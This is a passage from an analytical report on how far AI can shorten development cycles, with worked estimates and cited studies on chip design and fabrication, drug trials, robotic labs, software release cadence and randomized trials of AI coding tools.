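The dates come from Shan and colleagues, except the installation date for the first systems, which is OpenAI's plan. The May date follows from their statement that OpenAI had been working with physical chips for three months by late August. They count 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out, while OpenAI's nine months start at "initial design". The 16-month figure is closer to the lead time because deciding what to build and finding people to build it are part of the work.

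Sixteen months is still fast for a leading chip, and Shan and colleagues take it as proof that AI is speeding up chip design. But they also mention heavy spending, pragmatic design choices and a very strong team. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the core design but also had specialised help from Broadcom, an experienced chip company. Without a similar project that did not use AI, no one can tell how many months the models saved.

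OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that AI explored possible designs, shortened verification loops and improved the arithmetic circuits. According to the company, AI made one kind of computing block 8% smaller and another 10% smaller. Smaller blocks leave room for more computing on the same silicon, which increases the gain from each development cycle whether or not the cycle gets shorter.

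After the chips arrived, OpenAI also used AI to get three AI models that were not in the original plan running fast on Jalapeño within two months. Shan and colleagues watched some of the speed tests in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied all the numbers.

Even if the design had taken no time, most of the output would still have arrived 25 months after the start instead of 41. Some of that wait is due to OpenAI's inexperience and its place in the queue for factory space. Nvidia taped out its Rubin chip in October 2025 and began shipping it around August 2026, only ten months later.

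### What the factory has to do

A wafer for an advanced chip spent around 14 to 20 weeks in the factory, compared with an average of about 12 weeks for all chips, according to 2021 figures from the Semiconductor Industry Association that Wang cites. Newer nodes take longer because they need more steps. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that a 3 nm wafer needs 30 to 35 exposures to extreme ultraviolet light, and that ten exposure machines, which cost $150 million each, could process only about 15,000 wafers a month.

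Wafers spend most of their time in the factory waiting for a machine, according to EmbeddedRelated. By Little's law, a factory that starts 15,000 wafers a month and takes four months to finish each one has 60,000 in progress. The factory could finish each wafer sooner if it kept fewer in the queue, but then its most expensive machines would sometimes stand idle. AI that schedules the work better might shorten the queues. It can do less to shorten the processing steps themselves, because each layer has to be finished before the next is added.

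AI and faster computing already help chip production in limited ways. Nvidia, TSMC and Synopsys reported making some of the calculations used to produce masks 40 to 60 times faster. A 2026 industry analysis associated selected uses of AI in factories with 3–5% more output from the equipment. One study of NXP chips proposed dropping 42–74% of the test items for some products. Wang, who collects these figures, warns against treating them as reductions in lead time. A factory can produce more wafers a month without finishing each one sooner, and the dropped tests may be the quick ones.

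All this assumes that the factory already exists and the manufacturing process already works. TSMC's chief executive puts the lead time for a new node at five to seven years, including the factories. For the building alone, Meishi Journal's *3奈米晶圓廠建廠時程大解密* gives 18 to 24 months for site preparation and construction, 6 to 12 for the cleanroom and 3 to 6 for basic equipment. Done one after another, these stages take 27 to 42 months, and the factory must still install the machines that print the chips. The source is not strong, but the total is consistent with TSMC's longer figure.

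TSMC has responded to demand for AI chips by working on more factories at once. It now builds or converts nine factory sections a year, up from an average of four, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*. This increases chip output, but it did not require TSMC to build any one section faster. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI might eventually invent quicker ways to build factories, which would matter more than any saving in design.

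### How much of the lead time AI could remove

An invented AI chip gives a rough idea of what faster design could achieve. It uses an existing node, and the factory has room for it. The assumptions about its current lead time are:

- Design takes 24 months, within Sequoia's range. Verification takes half of that, as in the Siemens survey, and the other three stages share the rest equally, which is a guess.
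- Each trip through wafer processing and packaging takes six months, about as long as Jalapeño's first.
- Testing each version takes three months, the time OpenAI had spent on its first chips by August. OpenAI had not finished, so this may be too short.
- The chip needs one respin, and then a production batch.
- No stages overlap, although in practice many do.

In the second column of figures, AI is assumed to make all four design stages four times as fast and testing twice as fast. In the third, it is also assumed to find enough faults before tape-out to avoid the respin.

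| Stage | Months now | With faster design and testing | With no respin as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Logic design | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Verification | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Layout | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| First chips: wafers and packaging | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Testing | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Respin: wafers and packaging | 6 | 6 | – |
| Testing the respin | 3 | 1.5 | – |
| Production batch | 6 | 6 | 6 |
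| **Total** | **48** | **27** | **19.5** |

Design automation can directly shorten half of the 48-month lead time, while another 18 months depend on the factory. Faster design and testing cut the total by 44%, to 27 months. Wang's hypothetical scenarios for a chip save 14%, 32% and 50%, and differ mainly in how much AI speeds up verification and layout. The 27-month estimate is hopeful because it assumes a fourfold speed-up of verification, which appears only in the most optimistic of these scenarios.

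Avoiding the respin saves another 7.5 months, six of them in the factory, where AI can do little directly. But if hurried design caused one more respin, the company would lose over a third of the time it had saved. Because so few chips work the first time, an AI system that finds more faults could be worth more than one that writes code faster.

If design and testing took no time and the first version worked, the two remaining trips through the factory would still take a year. The company could save up to six months by starting the production batch before testing the first chips. Nvidia presumably overlapped some of these steps to ship Rubin within ten months of tape-out. But a serious fault would ruin the whole batch, and at a first-time success rate of 5%, few companies could afford that risk.

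## Drug discovery, materials and laboratory experiments

A drug company can work on a drug for twelve years before learning that it doesn't work, whereas a chip company usually learns whether its design works within a year of tape-out. Cells and animals take time to respond, and trials must follow patients long enough to show whether a treatment changes their disease. AI has begun to shorten the search for new molecules but has so far done much less to shorten trials.

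### From target to approval

Researchers start with a *target*, usually a protein that contributes to a disease. They look for molecules that act on it, then alter the best ones until they have a *candidate* that is potent and can reach the right part of the body. They test the candidate in animals before starting human trials. Phase I trials test its safety, often in a few dozen healthy volunteers. Phase II trials provide early evidence of whether it helps patients, and Phase III trials measure the benefit in hundreds or thousands of patients. A regulator then decides whether to approve the drug.

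In 2010 Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published typical figures for each stage:

| Stage | Years | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Finding molecules that act on the target | 1 | 80% |
| Choosing the most promising ones | 1.5 | 75% |
| Improving them into a candidate | 2 | 85% |
| Animal and other preclinical tests | 1 | 69% |
| Phase I | 1.5 | 54% |
| Phase II | 2.5 | 34% |
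| Phase III | 2.5 | 70% |
| Regulatory review | 1.5 | 91% |
| **Whole path** | **13.5** | **4%** |

The figures are old but still match what the industry reports. PhRMA, the American drug industry's lobby group, says a drug can take 10 to 15 years to reach the market. Nearly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials have historically failed, which is consistent with the approval rate of about 12% in the table.

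### Eroom's law

In 2012 the analyst Jack Scannell and three colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. Adjusted for inflation, the total fall was about 80-fold. They called this *Eroom's law*, after Moore's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards. The decline stopped around 2010, and output per dollar has partly recovered since.

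Many individual tasks became enormously faster during the long fall. Scannell and his colleagues noted that DNA sequencing had become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s, and that new methods let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many molecules in a year. Neither advance was enough to make drugs cheaper to develop. The four blamed several causes, including more cautious regulators and old drugs that were already hard to beat. They also thought companies had relied too heavily on testing huge numbers of molecules against isolated proteins, which is a poor way to predict what a molecule will do in a patient.

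In 2016, Scannell and Jim Bosley quantified that last problem by modelling drug research as a series of filters, each of which imperfectly predicts whether a molecule will work in people. Raising the correlation between a filter's predictions and real outcomes by 0.1 could help as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many molecules. If they are right, AI will help more by predicting failures than by proposing candidates faster.

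### The 2026 survey of drug companies

The top scientists at seven large drug companies say AI has cut the time needed to produce new molecules and move them into the clinic by as much as half, Reuters reported in November 2026 (reprinted in Ya Libnan's *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says*, 2026). The companies were AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb, Eli Lilly, GSK, Novartis, Novo Nordisk and Sanofi.

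Novo Nordisk gave the most informative figures because it reported the number of rounds and the length of each round separately. Its chemists used to design, make and test molecules in about eight rounds of eight weeks each. They now need about three rounds of four weeks. This cut the total from about 64 weeks to about 12, and more of the saving came from fewer rounds than from shorter ones. Novartis reported that the average time from the start of a project to a candidate had fallen from three years to between 18 months and two years.

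All these figures come from executives describing their own programmes, with no comparison group, and "as much as half" is a best case. Matt Truppo, who heads computational research at Sanofi, expects early discovery to take 20% to 25% less time within two years and perhaps half as long within five. Some of the other companies say they have already achieved reductions of this size.

Claims about how much time AI saves in drug development grew quickly during 2026. In January, large drugmakers and smaller biotechnology companies said that AI was saving them weeks on finding trial participants and drafting documents, but Aaj TV's *Drugmakers turn to AI to speed trials, regulatory submissions* (2026) reported that it had yet to find molecules that lead to major advances. By July, a survey of 80 industry insiders by the investment bank TD Cowen found savings of up to 70% in preclinical time and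 cost, according to Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026). Two months later, Axios published a more sceptical article, *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026).

The number of AI-enabled drug candidates in clinical trials has not jumped yet. Researchers counted 129 in March 2026, up from about 117 eight months earlier. Waqas Haque, a cancer doctor who worked on the count, expects a sharp rise over the next three years but doubts that regulators will approve these drugs any faster.

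### What halving the early stages would do

If AI halved the time spent on all work before human trials, that stage would fall from 5.5 years to 2.75, and the whole path from 13.5 years to 10.75, a saving of 20%. Even if that work took no time, eight years of trials and review would remain, so by Amdahl's law the path could become at most 1.7 times as fast.

A higher success rate would produce more drugs from the same number of candidates, but no single drug would reach patients sooner. At today's rates, a company has to put 8.6 candidates into Phase I, on average, for each approval. If AI doubled the chance of success in Phase II, from 34% to 68%, the company would need only 4.3.

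To compare the two, suppose one team works on a disease and starts looking for its next drug only when the last one has failed. Most drugs fail early, so the average attempt takes about nine years: 5.5 to find a candidate and 3.5 in trials and review. The last column below shows the average time the team would need to get a drug approved, assuming every search yields a candidate.

| Change | Path of a successful drug | Candidates per approval | Years to first approval, one attempt at a time |
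|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 years | 8.6 | 77 |
| Early stages take half as long | 10.75 years | 8.6 | 53 |
| Phase II success doubles | 13.5 years | 4.3 | 41 |
| Both | 10.75 years | 4.3 | 30 |

In practice, companies test many drugs at once, so patients don't wait 77 years. But when each attempt depends on lessons from the last failure, better predictions save more time than faster searches.

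There is little evidence that AI has improved drugs' chances of success after Phase I trials. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules had passed Phase I, well above the usual rate, while four of ten had passed Phase II, which is about average. Phase I mainly tests safety, so AI may be good at designing safe molecules but no better than people at choosing targets, though ten drugs are too few to tell. Pfizer's chief scientific officer, Chris Boshoff, wants to double the number of promising drugs the company can successfully test in late-stage trials, and says AI is helping gradually, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

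### Rentosertib, from 2019 to Phase III

Rentosertib, the AI-designed drug that has gone furthest in development, shows which stages of drug development take the most time. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine developed it to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Without treatment, half of patients die within two to three years.

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico found the inhibitor. One AI system ranked possible targets using data from patients' tissue, published papers and grant applications. The top-ranked target was TNIK, an enzyme that nobody had studied as a way to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF). A second system then generated molecules to fit a pocket in the enzyme. The first molecules bound strongly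 to TNIK but dissolved poorly, and liver enzymes broke them down too fast, so the team had to redesign them.

Insilico took about 18 months to go from target to candidate. *AI Meets IPF*, the company's own account on Springer Nature Communities, gives 30 months from the start of the project to the first tests in people, which began in the winter of 2021–22. Paul and colleagues' figures for the same stages add up to 5.5 years, so AI may have saved about three years.

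The trials then went no faster than usual. After tests in 78 healthy people, Insilico gave the drug or a placebo to 71 patients in China for 12 weeks. A journal published the results in June 2025, and in September 2026 Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received a dose in Phase III. Phases I and II and the preparations for Phase III therefore took more than four and a half years, compared with four years in the table.

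The 12-week results were promising but uncertain. Doctors measure IPF by *forced vital capacity*, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) reported in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* that forced vital capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 in those on placebo. Each of the four groups had only about 18 people. The uncertainty ranges reported for the two groups imply a difference of 119 millilitres, give or take about 130, so chance could explain it.

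Side effects are the other worry. IntuitionLabs, which sells AI services to drug companies, reports that 16 of the 71 patients stopped treatment early, seven of them because of liver problems. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* adds that the quality-of-life data were largely inconclusive and that the investigators called for longer, larger trials.

The Phase III trial of nerandomilast, another drug for the same disease, suggests how long the rest of rentosertib's development might take. It treated 1,177 patients from 36 countries for 52 weeks, according to AJMC (2025). The trial began in 2022, gave its first results in September 2024 and led to American approval in October 2025. If rentosertib succeeds at the same pace, it will reach patients in late 2029, about ten years after Insilico began, which would be quick for a new drug.

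### What AlphaFold changed

AlphaFold is a better test of AI's effect on a whole field, because it suddenly removed almost all the time and cost of one step of the research. The Google DeepMind system predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its genetic code. Finding a shape by experiment can take months or years and cost around $100,000. Researchers had found about 130,000 shapes this way since the 1970s. In July 2021 DeepMind published predictions for hundreds of thousands more.

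*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) finds that experimenters kept solving protein structures at the same rate after AlphaFold as before. This may be partly because they like the work they trained for. AlphaFold also usually predicts a protein's default shape, while researchers often want to know what the protein does when a drug or another protein is attached to it. An earlier comparison found that about 10% of the parts AlphaFold placed very confidently were in the wrong position.

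Experimenters did use AlphaFold's predictions to make their own work easier. The most common way to determine a protein's structure is to fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and work backwards from the resulting pattern, which is much simpler with a similar structure as a starting point. When no similar structure was known, more than half of the projects that reported a starting point were using an AlphaFold prediction by the end of the study.

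Hill and Stein measured the effect on other research by comparing proteins whose shape was already known with proteins whose shape AlphaFold revealed for the first time. Papers on the newly revealed group rose by 16% to 25% relative to the others, and by 35% to 40% in 2024. These increases start from a low base, as the proteins with known shapes had at least nine times as many papers on average beforehand.

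Hill and Stein counted published experiments that test whether a molecule acts on a given protein, and found no shift in this early drug research towards the newly revealed proteins by 2024. The estimate is imprecise and leaves out unpublished work inside drug companies, where much of the activity may be. Researchers still had many new targets available. The US National Institutes of Health estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins, and approved drugs act on only about 15% of them. The more likely explanation, which Hill and Stein suggest, is that a protein's shape is of little use to a drug company until biologists have established what the protein does and whether it matters in a disease. The extra papers may be the start of that work, in which case new drugs would follow years later.

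### More ideas than laboratories can test

Scientists in many fields now describe a similar backlog. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, September 2026), a study by researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, examined how scientists use AI. It combined about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain.

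The scientists said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. If someone finishes 40 hours of work in 33, they work about 1.2 times as fast. The gain may be smaller, because scientists also have to check AI's output. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of the time saved on checking.

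About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Having more hypotheses does little to help scientists who can't tell which ones are good.

The survey relies on people's own estimates, and its participants came from online panels, which may attract frequent users of AI. Google also sells the tools it is studying, which gives it a reason to exaggerate the hours saved but not the bottlenecks. The findings about bottlenecks are therefore easier to trust.

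Laboratory work gained less partly because AI systems handle text and code better than objects. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of 1,819 academic ChatGPT users, found the same pattern, with reading and writing making up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Laboratory results are also harder to check. A computer can check a mathematical proof almost as soon as a model writes it, so a model can try thousands of approaches and keep the one that works. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) points out that each test in biomedicine is slow and costly, and settles only part of the question.

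### Robotic laboratories

A robotic or "self-driving" laboratory is designed to remove the wait between an idea and its test. Software proposes an experiment, robots carry it out, instruments measure the result, and the software uses that result to choose the next experiment. This works best when the machines can make and measure a sample within hours, so it has spread further in chemistry and materials than in medicine. James Zou of Stanford University told Hall that automation becomes much harder when experiments involve animals.

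The best-known example is A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. It received a list of compounds that computers had predicted to be stable. For each one, a model trained on published papers generated a recipe, and robots mixed the powders and heated them in a furnace. Another model identified what had formed from the sample's X-ray pattern. If less than half of the sample was the intended compound, the software chose different ingredients or a different temperature and tried again. In November 2023 the team reported in *Nature* that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted.

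The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, with several colleagues, re-examined A-Lab's X-ray data and concluded in 2024 that it had discovered no new materials. About two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which different metals share the same positions at random. The predictions had given each metal its own position. A-Lab's leader, Gerbrand Ceder, accepted that a person could analyse the data better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

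The robots worked, but measurement was the weak step. A laboratory that misreads its results will choose its next experiments badly, no matter how fast it runs them.

Later projects avoided part of this problem by measuring performance directly. In 2025, MIT researchers described CRESt, a system that tested more than 900 mixtures of elements in three months to find a better fuel cell catalyst. The best mixture gave 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium, though palladium's high price makes it an easier benchmark to beat. A team at North Carolina State University continuously varied the ingredients flowing through a reactor and took measurements throughout, instead of waiting for each reaction to settle. This gave at least ten times as much data as earlier systems of this kind.

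OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks have also applied AI to a biology problem where tests are quick. In February 2026 they reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reaction mixtures for making proteins outside living cells. Ginkgo's robots tested the mixtures in six rounds, and the cost of making the protein used in the tests fell by 40% compared with the previous best method.

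The boldest claims come from people who sell such laboratories. Joseph Krause, chief executive of Radical AI, writes that developing a material can take ten years and up to $100 million because each round of trial and error takes weeks. In *New materials can cost 10 years and up to $100 million*, Krause (2026) says his company's robotic laboratory found 300 alloys of a certain kind in 16 weeks, while the whole field had reported experiments on 3,493 in 22 years. That is about six times the field's weekly rate, but the comparison is between one company's internal count and the results others chose to publish.

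It also covers only the first part of the ten years. Before engineers can use a new alloy in a turbine, they have to know whether it slowly stretches under load at high temperature. A typical test lasts 10,000 hours, or almost 14 months. For decades, engineers have shortened the test by running it hotter and extrapolating, but this works only if the alloy fails in the same way at both temperatures.

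### How the slow stages could get shorter

Amodei has told investors and the press that AI will make Alzheimer's disease, heart attacks and mental illness "relics of the past" in less than a decade. According to Newsroom America, *MIT Technology Review* called that impossible because a new drug typically spends seven years in human testing, which no algorithm can skip. It added that Isomorphic Labs, Google's AI drug company, had raised $5 billion but had not yet begun a human trial.

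Amodei has billions of dollars at stake in the optimistic view. But the seven-year figure describes how companies run trials now, and much of that time has little to do with biology. In the four and a half years between rentosertib's first human tests and Phase III, no patient in the Chinese trial took the drug for more than 12 weeks. Insilico must have spent most of the rest recruiting patients, analysing data, raising money and preparing the next trial. AI can help with several of these tasks, and companies can run others at the same time if they are willing to pay for work that a bad result would waste.

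Testing treatments in parallel can save a lot of time when their outcomes can be measured quickly. In March 2020 British researchers began RECOVERY, a trial of several COVID-19 treatments at once in hospitals across the country. Within about three months it had enrolled more than 11,000 patients and shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. The trial could produce this result so soon because it counted deaths within 28 days.

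Trials in IPF are much harder to shorten. In the trials of nintedanib, an older drug, patients on placebo lost a little over 200 millilitres of lung capacity in a year, and patients on the drug lost about 115. After three months the difference would have been about a quarter as large. Detecting an effect that small takes about 16 times as many patients, if their measurements vary as much. Sixteen times the size of nerandomilast's trial is nearly 19,000 people, and about 23,000 Americans develop IPF in a year, at the rate Ren and colleagues cite. A three-month trial would also miss any harm that appears later.

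Regulators can save time by judging a drug by a sign that changes before the patient's health does, such as the amount of a harmful protein in the brain. But the sign can improve without the patient getting better. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it cleared such a protein, although the evidence that it slowed the disease was disputed. The manufacturer discontinued the drug in 2024.

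Faster regulatory review is safer but saves less time. In 2025 the FDA announced a programme to review selected drugs in one to two months instead of ten to twelve, which would take less than a year off a 13.5-year development process. The agency also wants companies to do fewer animal tests. Eleven industry experts thought that AI and reduced animal testing together could cut time and costs by at least half within three to five years, according to Reuters' *AI-driven drug discovery picks up as FDA pushes to reduce animal testing* (2025). Preclinical tests take only about a year in Paul and colleagues' figures, so most of the time saved would have to come from other stages.

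Simulation could save more time, because it might let a company skip a trial altogether. Sanofi says it has already skipped one dose-selection study, saving at least a year, by using AI to work out the dose of the asthma drug lunsekimig from early biological data. Predicting whether a drug will work is much harder than predicting a dose, though, and a model can't learn to do it without data from many drugs that people have already tried.

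If AI and regulators together halved the time needed for the early stages, the trials and the review, the whole path would take just under seven years. Amodei's hope that a very effective drug could go from start to finish in about a year is plausible where patients improve within weeks. In IPF, however, the treatment period of one ordinary Phase III trial would take the whole year.

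## Software: release frequency and the output of programmers

Mozilla released Firefox 3 in June 2008, 20 months after Firefox 2. By the end of 2011 it was releasing a new version every six weeks, and since September 2026 it has released one every two weeks. Mozilla can release this often because a browser needs no factory or year-long trial in patients. Most of the change came before AI could write useful code, so it shows what shorter release intervals achieve without AI.

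### Release schedules for browsers and Windows

These are the intervals between major versions of three widely used programs:

| Program | Period | Time between major versions |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox | 2004 to early 2011 | 7 to 20 months |
| Firefox | 2011 to 2019 | 6 weeks |
| Firefox | 2020 to August 2026 | 4 weeks |
| Firefox | From September 1, 2026 | 2 weeks |
| Chrome | 2008 to 2010 | 3 to 5 months |
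| Chrome | 2010 to 2021 | 6 weeks |
| Chrome | 2021 to August 2026 | 4 weeks |
| Chrome | From September 8, 2026 | 2 weeks |
| Windows | 1995 to 2015 | 1 to 5 years |
| Windows | 2017 to 2021 | 6 months |
| Windows | Since 2021 | 1 year |

Google led the move to more frequent browser releases. Mason and Ravichandran (2026), in *Fresher features, faster fixes*, date its "Release Early, Release Often" philosophy to 2010. Mozilla followed a year later, and in 2026 it moved to the two-week schedule a week before Google did.

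Microsoft sped up its Windows releases and then slowed them down again. In October 2018 it withdrew a Windows 10 update within days because the update had deleted some users' files. The twice-yearly schedule sometimes felt too rushed and let bugs through, according to PC Gamer's *Mozilla is putting the pedal to the metal on major Firefox updates*. An operating system has to work with printers, graphics cards and programs from thousands of other companies, so it probably needs more testing than a browser. Some businesses don't want frequent browser releases, and Google is keeping an eight-week schedule for them, according to its *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle*.

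The interval also depends on what counts as a release. In *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151*, Meehan (2026) announced that Mozilla would publish a smaller update every week between major versions. Version 152 had six such updates, according to Mozilla's *Firefox new release cadence and what to expect* (2026). Counting the major version, that is seven releases in about four weeks, or one every four days. Firefox users were therefore already getting updates more often than every two weeks when Mozilla adopted the two-week schedule.

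### What made frequent releases possible

When software came on discs, every release had to be worth the cost of manufacturing and shipping it, and a serious fault stayed on people's computers until they got another disc. The internet removed most of that cost. Chrome also updated itself in the background, so users didn't have to install new versions themselves.

Companies replaced much of their manual testing with automated tests, small programs that check whether a larger one still works. A team can run thousands of these tests after every change instead of testing by hand for weeks before a release.

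Smaller releases make faults easier to trace, as they would if phones were released monthly. When Mozilla shortened Firefox's release cycle from six weeks to four, Kothari and Or expected each version to be easier to integrate because it would contain fewer changes (*Moving Firefox to a faster 4-week release cycle*, 2019). Frequent releases also shorten the wait after a missed deadline, from a year with yearly releases to two weeks with fortnightly ones. A team facing a year's wait may rush its work or hold up everyone else's.

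Companies also learned to limit the damage from faults that tests miss. They send a new version to volunteers first, then to a small share of ordinary users, and stop if crashes increase. They can also ship a new feature switched off and turn it on later. A phone maker with a faulty hinge can't do any of this, so most industries can't copy the browsers' schedule however fast their engineers work.

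### Releasing often and releasing reliably

DORA, a research programme that Google now runs, has surveyed software teams for about a decade. Its 2024 report sorted them into four groups:

| Group | Share of teams | How often they release | Time from finished code to release | Releases that cause a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | 19% | Several times a day | Under a day | 5% |
| High | 22% | Daily to weekly | A day to a week | 20% |
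| Medium | 35% | Weekly to monthly | A week to a month | 10% |
| Low | 25% | Monthly to six-monthly | One to six months | 40% |

The fastest teams had the fewest failures, so frequent releases don't have to be careless. But the high group released more often than the medium group and had twice as many failures per release. The survey also relies on respondents' own estimates and can't separate cause from effect. Teams may release daily because their software is already reliable.

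DORA's "lead time" runs from finished code to release, so it excludes the weeks or months a team spends deciding what to build and writing it. A team with a lead time of one day may still need a year to develop a feature.

Firefox's switch to more frequent releases in 2011 is a better test of cause and effect, because researchers could compare the same program before and after. Foutse Khomh and colleagues did this in 2012 and found that users did not experience significantly more bugs after a release under the new schedule. Mozilla fixed bugs faster but fixed a smaller share of them, and the browser tended to crash sooner after people opened it. Users also moved to new versions more quickly.

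Mika Mäntylä and colleagues analysed more than 300,000 runs of mostly manual Firefox tests from 2006 to 2012. Under the rapid schedule, testers covered a narrower range of features but examined the riskiest ones more deeply. Mozilla also found it harder to build a large community of volunteer testers.

In a 2016 study of 72,114 Firefox issue reports, Daniel Alencar da Costa and colleagues found that, surprisingly, finished work took a median of 50 days longer to reach a release under the rapid schedule than under the old one. One likely reason is that Mozilla used to send out many fixes in minor updates between major versions, whereas under the new system each change had to pass through several test versions first. A history of Firefox on the website of EPFL, a Swiss university, describes Mozilla's 2011 plan as a 16-week development cycle. With a release every six weeks, nearly three versions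 would be in progress at once, by Little's law.

### Whether programs improved faster

Mozilla has told users not to expect twice as many features from the two-week schedule. In an announcement that Chipp.in quotes, it calls the schedule an experiment and adds that features "can still take the time they need to bake."

More frequent releases shorten the wait for users. If programmers finish features at random times, each feature waits half the release interval on average, so moving from four weeks to two saves one week. A feature that took six months to build then reaches users less than 4% sooner. The 2011 switch from 20 months to six weeks could save far more time on large features that had to wait for a major version, since their average wait would fall from ten months to three weeks.

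Nobody has a good yearly measure of how useful a browser is, but Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson's *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021) measures one kind of progress in software over many decades. It traces the best known algorithms, or step-by-step methods, for 113 families of computing problems. For example, sorting a million items by comparing every item with every other takes about a trillion steps, while a better algorithm takes about 20 million, or 50,000 times fewer. For a thousand items, the better algorithm takes only about 100 times fewer steps.

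The gain from a better algorithm depends on the size of the problem, so the comparison with hardware does too. Sherry and Thompson found that 18% of algorithm families improved faster than computer hardware for problems with a thousand items, 30% for a million and 43% for a billion. About half of the families hardly improved. Progress often came in rare jumps, so an average yearly rate can be misleading.

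These figures count theoretical steps, usually for the hardest case, and ignore practical matters such as how fast a computer can fetch data from memory. They also describe the best published algorithm rather than the one in people's software. Releasing every two weeks lets a company put a new algorithm into use sooner, but it does not help anyone discover one. If AI makes such discoveries more often, software could improve faster with the same release intervals.

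### Randomized trials of AI coding tools

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three of the first large trials of AI coding tools, which covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers with access to a tool that suggests code as they type completed 26% more tasks, give or take about 20 percentage points.

A smaller trial then found the opposite. In early 2025, the research nonprofit METR asked 16 experienced developers to work on their own open-source projects, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, considered how the results might have varied if the trial were repeated, and put the probability of a slowdown at 66% to 79%. The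 result was therefore much less certain than most reports suggested. It is also out of date, because the trial used tools from before June 2025.

METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten who had taken part in the first trial, AI cut the time per task by 18%, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, it cut the time by 4%, with a plausible range from 15% less to 9% more.

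METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

Leaving out even a few tasks that AI greatly speeds up can hide most of its effect. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take four hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand but two with AI. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 38, or by 32%. If the developer submits only the first nine, AI appears to save nothing.

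In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR concluded that newer models materially speed developers up, but it could not say by how much. METR's later study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the problem by giving everyone the same task and some AI help. Participants had eight hours of their own working time to make a script for training an AI model run faster. METR randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast. The speed-up over working without AI is presumably larger, at least on a task like this one, where both the person and the AI can easily measure success.

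### An order to double output

Output across a whole company is more relevant to the length of a cycle. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief ordered them to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in *pull requests*, sets of changes that a programmer proposes to a program. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

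AI may not have caused all of that increase. He and colleagues attributed a 1.5-fold increase to AI by comparing developers who used it with coworkers who did not in the same month. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026. Better AI tools throughout the company or something unrelated could explain it, so the true effect of AI is between a 1.5-fold and a 2.09-fold increase.

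The typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Pull requests for new features roughly doubled. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though it would not reveal code that will be hard to maintain in two years.

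AI-written pull requests took 22% longer from the first saved code to approval than others of similar size by the same person in the same month, so the extra output did not come from shorter cycles. If every pull request took 22% longer while output doubled, Little's law implies that the company would have about two and a half times as many in progress as before.

The delay came largely from review, where a colleague checks the code before it goes into the program. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. It coped by letting AI do more of the checking:

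| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |

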